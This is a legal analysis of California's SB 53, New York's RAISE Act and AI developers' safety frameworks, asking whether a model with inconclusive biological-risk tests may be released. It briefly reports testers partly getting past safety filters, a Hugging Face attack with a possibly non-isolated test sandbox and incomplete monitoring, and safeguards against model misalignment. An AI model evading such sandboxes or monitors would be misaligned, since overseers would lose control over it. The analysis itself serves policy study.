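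Suppose the example developer announced that its model "cannot help anyone build a biological weapon". Nobody knows whether this is true, and the Attorney General could not easily prove it false. But the statement is misleading, because it implies evidence that the company does not have. The Attorney General could prove this from the company's own test reports without establishing what the model can do. In this one respect, an evidence gap makes a case easier to bring, because the court would be deciding what the company knew.

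Selective statements raise the same problem. "Expert testers found the model useless" would be misleading if only some of the developer's testers found it useless. "We believe the risk is acceptable" is harder to attack because it reports an opinion, but a court would probably ask what the opinion was based on. If the tests were inconclusive, the company would need another basis, such as good evidence that its filters work.

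The Act exempts a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so an executive who sincerely but carelessly believed that the model was harmless would not qualify. A company would be protected if it ran good capability tests, truthfully reported that its model had failed them all, and later learned from a better test that the model was capable. The Act does not specify who must prove good faith and reasonableness. A party that relies on an exception ordinarily has to establish it, so the burden would probably fall on the developer.

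The ban covers what companies assert, and it is less clear how it applies to omissions. A large developer that left inconclusive results out of its transparency report would separately violate the requirement to publish a compliant document. A smaller developer has no duty to summarise its tests and could lawfully say nothing about them.

### Penalties, and the laws that remain in force

Section 22757.15 of the statute sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, with no higher maximum for repeat offenders. The penalty applies when a developer fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. Secondary sources disagree about the maximum. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives up to $10 million for repeated violations,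 a figure that does not appear in the statute.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only large frontier developers are subject to it. Smaller developers have duties under the Act, but the penalty section does not cover them, even if they lie about catastrophic risk.

A company with $5 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in under two hours. The total penalty could exceed $1 million, because the Act does not define what counts as a single violation. If each misleading statement counts separately, a company that made the same false claim in ten interviews could owe $10 million. Under SB 1047, a single first violation that caused harm could have brought a penalty of up to $50 million if the model cost $500 million to train.

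The savings clauses in Section 5 of the Act matter more to a careless developer than the fine does. They provide that the Act's duties are cumulative with those under other laws, relieve nobody of other obligations, and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A developer that has published a perfect framework and an honest transparency report therefore gains no immunity if its model contributes to an attack. Only the Attorney General may sue for the penalty, but injured people can still sue on other grounds. The legislature also declared that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, and claimants may cite this finding in negligence cases.

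Under Section 5, the Act does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The Act also overrides local rules adopted in 2025 or later that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco could not adopt a stricter rule of that kind for the companies based there.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about certain problems. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the law. Someone who knew that the company's public claims went beyond its test results could report the claims as a violation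 without showing that the model was dangerous. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. This is the heaviest burden of proof that SB 53 places on a developer.

### No limit, no safety case, no ban

In the terms used for the EU Act, SB 53 imposes duties to follow a process and to disclose, and the developer designs the process. SB 53 sets no level of acceptable risk and does not require a safety case. A framework describes how a company makes decisions in general, and a transparency report summarises what the company found, but neither has to include an argument that a particular model is acceptably safe. No clause forbids a release because of the model's risk, and SB 53 does not empower the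 Attorney General to seek an injunction against a release, though other laws might.

The Attorney General has the burden of proving a violation. The easiest violations to prove are a missing document, a broken promise or a misleading claim, none of which depends on whether the model is dangerous. Courts can therefore decide these cases without answering a scientific question that nobody can answer yet. But two developers with identical evidence gaps can be in opposite legal positions if one promised in its framework to withhold a model with such gaps and the other promised only to consider the release carefully.

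California has since legislated again without filling this gap. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, concluded in November that no state law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit. On 18 November 2026, Newsom presented recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout training, development and release, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature adopted these proposals, the state would for the first time have its own measure of whether a model was safe enough, and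 an inconclusive test might then count against the developer.

### The example developer in California

The example developer used more than 10^26 operations and earns billions of dollars a year, so it is a large frontier developer with a frontier model. To release the model on 15 December 2026, it must have published a framework and followed it, and it must publish a transparency report by the time of release. The report must summarise the disagreement among the expert testers, the partial breaches of the filters, and the involvement of outside testers. With light editing, the board's one-page summary would be a reasonable draft of the report's section on biological risk.

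The company does not have to send the report to any California authority or wait for a reply. It can report that its tests do not settle whether the model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and that a patient attacker might get past its filters, and release the model the same day. Under the Code of Practice, which the company has signed, it could not release the model on the same evidence. In California, the release would be unlawful only if the company had promised something stricter in its framework. If it had, and amended the framework on 14 December, it would have until 13 January 2027 to publish the change and its reasons.

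A developer's marketing creates more legal risk than the release itself. If the launch announcement called the model "proven safe", the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the statement, and could use the transparency report published the same day to show that it was misleading.

If SB 1047 had become law, an executive at the developer would have had until 14 January 2027 to send the Attorney General a signed statement assessing whether the developer's protocol might fail to prevent a critical harm. The Attorney General could then have asked a court to take the model off the market, but would have had to persuade the court that a risk nobody could measure was unreasonable.

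## New York, 2025–2026: a release ban signed and then repealed

New York went further than California, because its governor signed a release ban into law. The state legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature rewrite it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the rewritten version, which follows SB 53 and contains no ban. From 1 January 2027, a developer that cannot show that its model's risk is acceptable may still release the model in New York if it registers with a new state office and does not mislead anyone about the risk.

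### The ban as signed

The original law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It set the same size and cost thresholds for a frontier model as SB 1047. Unlike SB 53, the Act also covered smaller models that a developer had trained to imitate a frontier model, a technique called knowledge distillation, if the computing power for the smaller model cost more than $5 million.

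Under Section 1421(2), these companies could not deploy any frontier model whose release "would create an unreasonable risk" of what the Act called critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model that committed a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, except use for development, evaluation and legal compliance.

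A separate clause required "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk before any release. The developer also had to publish a safety protocol that described in detail how it tested for such a risk, and keep test records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. The Attorney General could see the protocol with almost no redactions, and could sue for an injunction or for fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike the fines in SB 1047, these did not depend on actual or imminent harm.

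### What the ban would have meant in an evidence gap

As under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, a word the Act did not define. Assembly Member Alex Bores, one of the Act's two sponsors, said in a statement quoted by Hoodline (2025) that a company should not release a model if its "own testing shows" an unreasonable risk. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described the ban the same way. On that narrow reading, inconclusive tests would not have triggered the ban. But the clause did not mention the company's tests, so a developer could have violated it without running any.

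An unmeasured risk can be unreasonable if risk depends on what people know at the time. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend takes an unreasonable risk even if the road turns out to be empty. I think a court would have preferred this reading, because it is how lawyers ordinarily use the word "risk". The ban's words "would create" give some support to another reading, in which risk is a fact about the model. The Attorney General would then have had to prove that the model really could give expert-level help, which nobody can do in an evidence gap.

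The driver's risk is unreasonable partly because the driver would lose so little by waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance that a model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon and, independently, a 25 percent chance that a patient attacker could get past its filters. Releasing the model then carries a 5 percent chance of putting that help within an attacker's reach. A court could more easily call that risk unreasonable if the company had refused a month of further tests that might have settled the question than if it had already run the best tests available and restricted access as far as it could.

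For biological weapons, however, the Act's definition of critical harm contained a serious obstacle. When another person inflicted the harm, the law attributed it to the developer only under three conditions:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing the harm about.
- The other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
- The developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it through alternative design, security measures or safety protocols.

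A terrorist who used a chatbot to make a pathogen would be such a person, so the Attorney General would have had to show that the model's help would matter, which the tests had left open. An attack with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is foreseeable but hardly probable, so the case would also have depended on a loose reading of "probable", which courts sometimes adopt in cases about accidents. A company with the best filters available could have argued that it could not reasonably have done more to prevent an attack. The Attorney General's best reply would have been that limiting the model to vetted users is also a safety protocol.

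The Attorney General would probably have lost a case based on the ban alone while the evidence on biological weapons remained inconclusive. A case based on the safeguards clause would have been somewhat stronger, since partly broken filters are evidence that the safeguards were not appropriate. The ban would have worked better against a model that might escape its developer's control and commit crimes by itself, because the harm would not have depended on another person's actions after the release.

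### Why the ban disappeared

New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill the legislature has already passed by agreeing to sign it if the legislature then passes an amending law, known as a chapter amendment. People who had reviewed Hochul's proposal told The American Prospect that it struck the entire text of the RAISE Act. The replacement copied SB 53 almost verbatim, City & State (2025) reports, and the two sides seemed at first to have reached a stalemate.

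The governor's official reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as she wrote in her signing memorandum (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This is a fair criticism of the ban, since a developer with inconclusive tests could not have known before a launch whether it would break the law. But the legislature could have fixed this by listing what a court should consider, as SB 1047 did for its duties of reasonable care. Instead, the rewrite removed the limit on risk and let each company set its own thresholds, which is no more specific.

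Supporters of the rewrite also wanted the two states to have the same rules. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) quotes the argument that a framework like California's would amount to a national standard, and reports that the sponsors had wanted California's law to be a minimum. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

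AI companies and start-ups had asked for this outcome, urging the state to follow SB 53 more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). WRVO (2025) reports that their lobbyists had taken their case to Hochul. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the other sponsor, warned against giving in to "Big Tech and VC bullies", as Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reports. This does not prove that lobbying decided the matter, because a governor worried about vague or conflicting rules could have chosen the same text. Gounardes later called the signed law an "enormous win" for safety, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

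The sponsors did win back some stricter terms. Fox News describes a draft with a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* describes a $1 million cap on fines. The final law has a 72-hour deadline and a $3 million maximum for repeat violations. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the release ban was removed. It also lists an annual outside audit among the provisions cut, although the bill the legislature passed contained no audit requirement.

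If the dates are read literally, the ban on unreasonably risky releases may nevertheless have been in force for eight days. The original Act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026. The amendment moved that date to 1 January 2027, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March, as Davis Wright Tremaine reports.

### How the final law differs from California's

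The final text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), copies most of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports must cover the same subjects in both states. The two laws differ mainly in reporting and supervision.

| | RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | RAISE Act from 1 January 2027 | California's SB 53 |
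|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Who receives the reports | Attorney General and state homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
| Registration and fees | No | Yes, for large developers | No |
| Rulemaking | No power | Power to implement the Act | No broad power |
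| Maximum penalty per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Injunction under the Act | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | No | No | Yes |

The 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it has, so a company cannot wait until it is certain. But New York now uses California's definition of an incident, which does not cover an inconclusive test or the discovery that a filter fails. Under the original Act, the "critical failure" of a technical control was reportable if it provided demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. A company that found a simple way around its biology filter would probably have had to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours.

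The final law is stricter than the original about false and misleading statements. The original punished only knowing falsehoods and misleading omissions connected with the required documents. The final law copies California's broader ban, which applies even if the developer did not know that a statement was misleading. A developer could therefore be penalized in both states for saying in an interview, without a sound basis, that its model is harmless.

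The new office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Its first full-time employee, announced in September 2026, is Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The Attorney General created a separate AI enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). DIGIT collects reports and registrations and can fine companies that fail to register, while the Attorney General has to sue for the larger penalties.

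### A registration that resembles a licence

Under Section 1428, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the office's costs. A developer therefore legally needs a current statement to release a model in the state, or even to train one there. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* also describes the statement as due before development, deployment or operation.

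The statement, which has almost nothing to do with safety, must give the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts for officials. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the ownership of the model or other reported information changes. The office may prescribe the form and require further information, but the Act does not let it refuse or revoke a registration because a model is dangerous. A company could file an accurate statement, pay its share and release a model whose tests were inconclusive.

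A company that does not register owes $1,000 for each day it fails to file, or $365,000 for a full year, plus its unpaid share of the costs. The office must first give it notice and a hearing. The Attorney General could arguably also seek up to $1 million, because the Act penalises a failure to transmit a required document. The Act does not provide for a court order against an unregistered developer's model, but it leaves remedies under other laws intact.

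### Could the office write a safety standard?

Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". A bold regulator might argue that this power is enough to set a limit on risk. Frameworks must contain protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risk, so the office could try to specify how much mitigation is enough. The legislature's findings also call for due care proportionate to foreseeable risks.

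This argument would probably fail. The provisions that the office may implement require a company to describe and follow its own decisions. A rule against releasing models above a certain risk would add a duty that the legislature repealed in the same law. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on the issue. Here the legislature agreed on a ban and then repealed it, which is even stronger evidence that it did not leave the question to an agency.

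The office has more freedom to require information. Under section 1429, it "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements that would facilitate safety and transparency, such as the transmission of frameworks to the office. A court would probably read this as a power to adopt such requirements, because the provision would otherwise have little effect. A company might still argue that the office may only consider them.

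The office could therefore probably require every developer to explain in a standard form what its tests left unresolved and why it released the model anyway. It could perhaps even require a safety case, since the rule would concern the publication of a document. It could not prohibit the release if the safety case was weak. Such a rule would still matter in an evidence gap, because the developer would have to admit in writing that it could not complete the safety case or risk a penalty for a misleading one.

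The department does not appear to have proposed any regulations by early December 2026, though it has opened registration. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that the department may seek a leading role in AI, as it did in cybersecurity, and considers both states' laws prime targets for a federal challenge. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including the RAISE Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

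In October 2026 Gounardes returned to the idea of stopping a release when he and Assembly Member Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as the RAISE Act 2.0. Under the bill, as StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes it, state-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' risk assessments, and DIGIT could limit the computing power that companies use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could ask a court to restrict a model's release in New York. The state would presumably still have to persuade a judge, but it would have evidence from examiners who did not work for the developer. The bill has not become law.

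### The example developer in New York

The example developer launches its model on 15 December 2026, 17 days before the RAISE Act takes effect, so New York does not require a transparency report for the launch. From 1 January, the company will be operating a frontier model in the state. It must have filed its disclosure statement by then, and must publish and follow a framework that covers the model. Its first substantial modification of the model after that date will require a transparency report, which can be the same document it publishes in California.

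If the original Act had remained in force, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop the December launch. The strongest evidence would have been that outside testers had partial success against the filters, and that the company gave them only a few weeks. The company would have answered that nobody had shown that its model could help build a weapon, or that an attack was a probable consequence of the release. A judge might have been more willing to order another month of testing than to forbid the release altogether.

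The Code of Practice may lead the company to delay the launch anyway. If the company gives the testers another 20 business days, the release will fall in January 2027, when New York's final rules apply in full. The company would then have to register before the release and publish its inconclusive results by launch day, but it would not need the office's approval.

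## Developers' own safety frameworks as binding rules in 2026

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so whether a developer may release a model in California if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable depends on the wording of its own framework. OpenAI's framework comes fairly close to promising to withhold a model in that case. Anthropic removed a similar promise from its best-known safety policy in February 2026, but it wrote a different document for SB 53.

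### Which document the law enforces

AI companies wrote safety policies before any law required them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Both companies have kept these policies voluntary and written separate documents to comply with the law.

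Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. It sets out tiers for judging a model's capabilities and describes the company's approach to safeguards, model weight security, and incidents. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary, even where it went beyond the law or differed from it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed on 28 May 2026. It is both the company's SB 53 framework and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice.

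The penalty for breaking one's own framework applies most clearly to these legal documents. If Anthropic departed from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the Attorney General would need another argument, such as that the company had misled the public by claiming to follow it. OpenAI's legal document refers readers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on releases, so the state could also argue that the document incorporates that part of the framework.

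### OpenAI: a promise with a gap in the middle

OpenAI's legal framework sorts biological and chemical capabilities into three tiers. A model reaches the second when it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the third when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human help. OpenAI treats what testers draw out of a model as the minimum it can do, though passing a test does not prove that the model has reached a tier. OpenAI also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. This describes past practice, as an example of a safety margin, so a court might not treat it as a promise to do the same next time.

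Under OpenAI's framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and may deploy it if the risk falls within acceptable levels, allowing for safety margins. Neither rule covers a model whose risk OpenAI cannot classify as acceptable or unacceptable. The Code's release condition does cover such a model, because it applies to risks "not determined to be acceptable".

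The better reading is that OpenAI must hold the model back in that case too. A rule that a company may release a model when the risk is acceptable ordinarily implies that it may not otherwise. OpenAI also promises to document why the risks are acceptable and when that justification might foreseeably fail, which it can hardly do without deciding whether they are acceptable. If this reading is right, the condition has more force in California than in the EU. OpenAI wrote it into its SB 53 framework, so California's Attorney General can enforce it, whereas signing the EU's Code creates no legal obligation to follow it.

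The voluntary policy is stricter than the legal framework in some respects. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal advisory group recommends releasing a model with "High" capability only if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Otherwise, the group can ask for more tests or propose a narrower release, though the company's leaders may reject its advice. For the higher "Critical" level in cybersecurity and biology, the policy requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The legal framework defines its third tier for cyberattacks and biological weapons in almost the same words but does not require a halt.

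OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much discretion even the stricter wording leaves developers. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet new security controls. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level.

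OpenAI arguably promised a halt and delivered a partial pause, but the clause is a poor basis for a penalty because the company has two defensible answers. It could say that it had not yet found the capability to be Critical, or that the halt lasts only until it has specified safeguards, and it specified them as it went along.

The Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

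### Anthropic: from a pause to a weighing of benefits

Anthropic's policy once came closer to placing the burden of proof on the company. From October 2024, it required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each dangerous capability. If Anthropic could not make that case, it needed stronger safeguards, and it had committed not to train or release models without adequate ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes this commitment to pause as part of the policy that Anthropic replaced on 24 February 2026.

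Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the reason as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a press statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

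Anthropic's current policy separates what it recommends to the whole industry from what it will do alone. If a model could help people with basic training make a known weapon, the policy recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that such users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Such an argument is close to a safety case for the safeguards. On its own, Anthropic commits to keeping its existing protections or better ones, including automatic filters at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers. It expects to meet the industry standard for this threat but does not guarantee it.

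Anthropic then explains in a Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks that remain. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. If the argument depends heavily on the risk that rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve.

Anthropic retains two firm commitments to delay, both for models that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. It will delay if it has such a model and clearly leads the field, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. A gap in the evidence about biological weapons triggers neither commitment. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

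If a developer adopted the same text to comply with SB 53, its framework would be weak. The law would require the company to make a decision, give reasons and keep safeguards no worse than its earlier ones, but never to conclude that the risk was acceptable.

### Google DeepMind: a safety case approved in-house

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the company's protocols for severe risks. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, it bars broad deployment of a model until an internal governance body has approved a documented safety case. This is the most demanding of the three companies' promises for a developer whose evidence is incomplete, because a safety case must establish its conclusion, which an inconclusive test does not do.

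The promise would bind Google in California only if the company uses this document as its SB 53 framework. Even then, the body that approves safety cases is Google's own. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April revision, welcomes its stricter security standard but finds the new governance section thin and outside accountability limited. The Attorney General could easily prove that no approved safety case existed, but would find it much harder to prove that an approved one was too weak.

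### A year of revisions

Developers changed these documents often in 2026, as the main changes show.

| Date | Document | Change and stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Replaced the commitment to pause, because one company's pause might leave the field to less careful rivals |
| 2 April | Version 3.1 | Clarified that Anthropic may consider pausing outside the two listed cases, and changed how it measures automated research to reflect its original intent |
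| 17 April | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Raised the security standard for misuse risks and added a governance section |
| 29 April | Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports |
| 26 May | Version 3.3 | Revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, to match the threat better |
| 28 May | Frontier Governance Framework | New OpenAI document to meet legal requirements in California and the EU |
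| 8 July | Version 3.4 | Revised the threshold for automated research again, and limited access to unredacted Risk Reports, because some details were highly sensitive |

OpenAI also announced in August that it would change its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the decision to models approaching the thresholds in the framework, which mostly dates from 2023.

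Anthropic made the 26 May revision two weeks before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the models it was least sure about when it came to help with novel weapons. The changelog does not record whether the new threshold was higher or lower than the old one, and the dates alone do not show that the launch prompted the change. The timing of amendments still matters, because a company usually learns which of its thresholds is inconvenient while testing the model it wants to release.

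### Changing the rule before the release

SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish and justify a change to its framework, and requires no waiting period or state approval. A developer whose framework forbids a release can therefore probably change the framework and release the model the next day.

The Act does not settle whether a modified framework can take effect before it is published, but a court would probably accept that it can, because the 30-day period makes sense only on that reading. The alternative is that a company must comply with its published framework until the new one appears. That reading would protect the public better, and it fits the requirement to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a single framework.

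The ban on misleading statements limits the manoeuvre more effectively. Suppose a company privately relaxes its rule, releases the model, and leaves the strict version on its website for another four weeks. During that time it is telling the public that it manages catastrophic risk in a way it has abandoned. The company must also publish a transparency report on the day of release summarising the steps it took under its framework, so it would have to either disclose the new rule there or mislead readers about it. A careful lawyer would advise publishing the amendment before the launch.

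An amendment also cannot excuse an earlier breach. If the company released the model on Tuesday and changed the rule on Wednesday, the Attorney General could still seek a penalty for the release. Internal messages would show when the company actually made the change, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report a backdated amendment.

A framework can set its own amendment procedure, which binds the company until it validly changes that procedure. OpenAI promises to present material updates to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but does not promise to wait for their approval. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter, requiring the board to approve changes and the company to publish them by the day they take effect, up to 30 days earlier than SB 53 requires. SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify changes but does not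 require a framework to limit its own amendment any further, so the weakest procedure is the easiest for a developer to adopt.

Moving a promise out of the binding document is safer for a company than amending the promise there. When Anthropic announced its SB 53 compliance framework, it praised the law for ensuring that companies could not later abandon safety practices "quietly". Two months later, it openly abandoned its commitment to pause, but because that commitment was in its voluntary policy, SB 53 probably did not require it to justify the change. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, says Anthropic could always revise its policy but was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

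### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53, accusing OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that the group argued the model had triggered the "High" level for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without the required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). The complaint relied on a loosely worded promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the company had not yet published its separate framework for legal compliance.

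The dispute is over how to read a table in that framework. For each dangerous capability, one column describes the risk and the next lists the safeguards. The list for High cyber capability includes safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But the risk description beside it mentions misalignment only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI told Fortune that the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had explained its reading in the safety report published with the model.

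OpenAI's reading is plausible, because safeguards normally address the risk they are listed against. The Midas Project's reading is closer to the literal text, and another table in the same framework supports it. Under long-range autonomy, that table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model has High capability in any main category, though the column is headed "Potential response". Neither reading is clearly correct. The reference to internal deployment also makes the complaint harder to prove, because the state would have to show how OpenAI was using the model internally, not only that it had released it.

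The two readings also differ in what the Attorney General must prove. If the safeguards are necessary only when a model has long-range autonomy, the Attorney General must prove that the model has it. If they are necessary for every model at the High level, no such proof is needed. A developer that cannot tell whether its model has a capability therefore benefits from making its promises conditional on that capability, but is at a disadvantage if it promised to act "unless we can rule it out."

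The group replied that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. The argument has some merit, because a safety report that narrows an earlier promise resembles an amendment to the framework made without the formal publication that SB 53 requires. OpenAI would answer that explaining a rule does not change it.

A representative of the Attorney General told Fortune that the office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but did not announce a case. Fortune mentioned possible penalties in the millions of dollars. The maximum is $1 million per violation, so a total that high would require several violations. No public enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December 2026.

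In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In its letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), the coalition accuses OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. The demand was not an action under SB 53, which only California's Attorney General can enforce.

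California could nevertheless compare the attack with OpenAI's legal framework, which had been public since May. In it, OpenAI promised that its models run in sandboxes (closed environments) with outgoing connections restricted by default, and that it continuously monitors the environments around its frontier models. In August it admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. A prosecutor could present this as a broken promise, although OpenAI could reply that monitoring its computer systems for intruders is different from monitoring everything a model does in them. Although the attack fell outside the law's definition of a reportable incident, the duty to follow the framework might have covered some of what went wrong.

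### Does the law reward vague promises?

SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that promises only to "consider" a danger can hardly break its promise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law requires little of companies, which adopt a plan of their choice, can change it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it.

The documents of 2026 are consistent with this objection. OpenAI's binding framework omits both the halt at the Critical level and the clause that had led to the complaint three months earlier. This does not prove that the law caused either omission, since OpenAI had other reasons for a separate document, including the EU's requirements, and its voluntary policy was already vague in places. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that policy, had objected that it set no level of assurance for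 safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment".

Defenders of the law reply that publication exposes a vague framework to customers, journalists and rivals. Publicity does draw criticism. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted any lab's promises. But Anthropic has kept the change through four further revisions. Market pressure can also lead developers to weaken their promises, as Anthropic said it had in its own case.

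The ban on misleading statements is a better answer, but it only stops a company from advertising stricter safety standards than its framework contains, not from writing a framework that is vague without being misleading. The EU's Code is a more useful check on developers that have signed it, because it requires them to set measurable tiers and explain why the risk at each is acceptable. OpenAI uses one document for both California and the EU, so making the text vaguer for California would also weaken its position in the EU. Developers that have not signed the Code lack this reason to be precise.

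### The example developer under two frameworks

Suppose the example developer had published OpenAI's legal framework as its own. The developer's tests cannot rule out expert-level help with a biological weapon, which is an example of the framework's second tier. The safety margin would lead the company to assume that the model had reached that tier. The company would then need to conclude that its filters reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and document why. According to the board's summary, nobody knows whether the filters would stop a patient attacker. If the company released the model on 15 December with only that summary on file, it would probably violate SB 53. The Attorney General could prove the case from the missing justification without showing that the model was dangerous.

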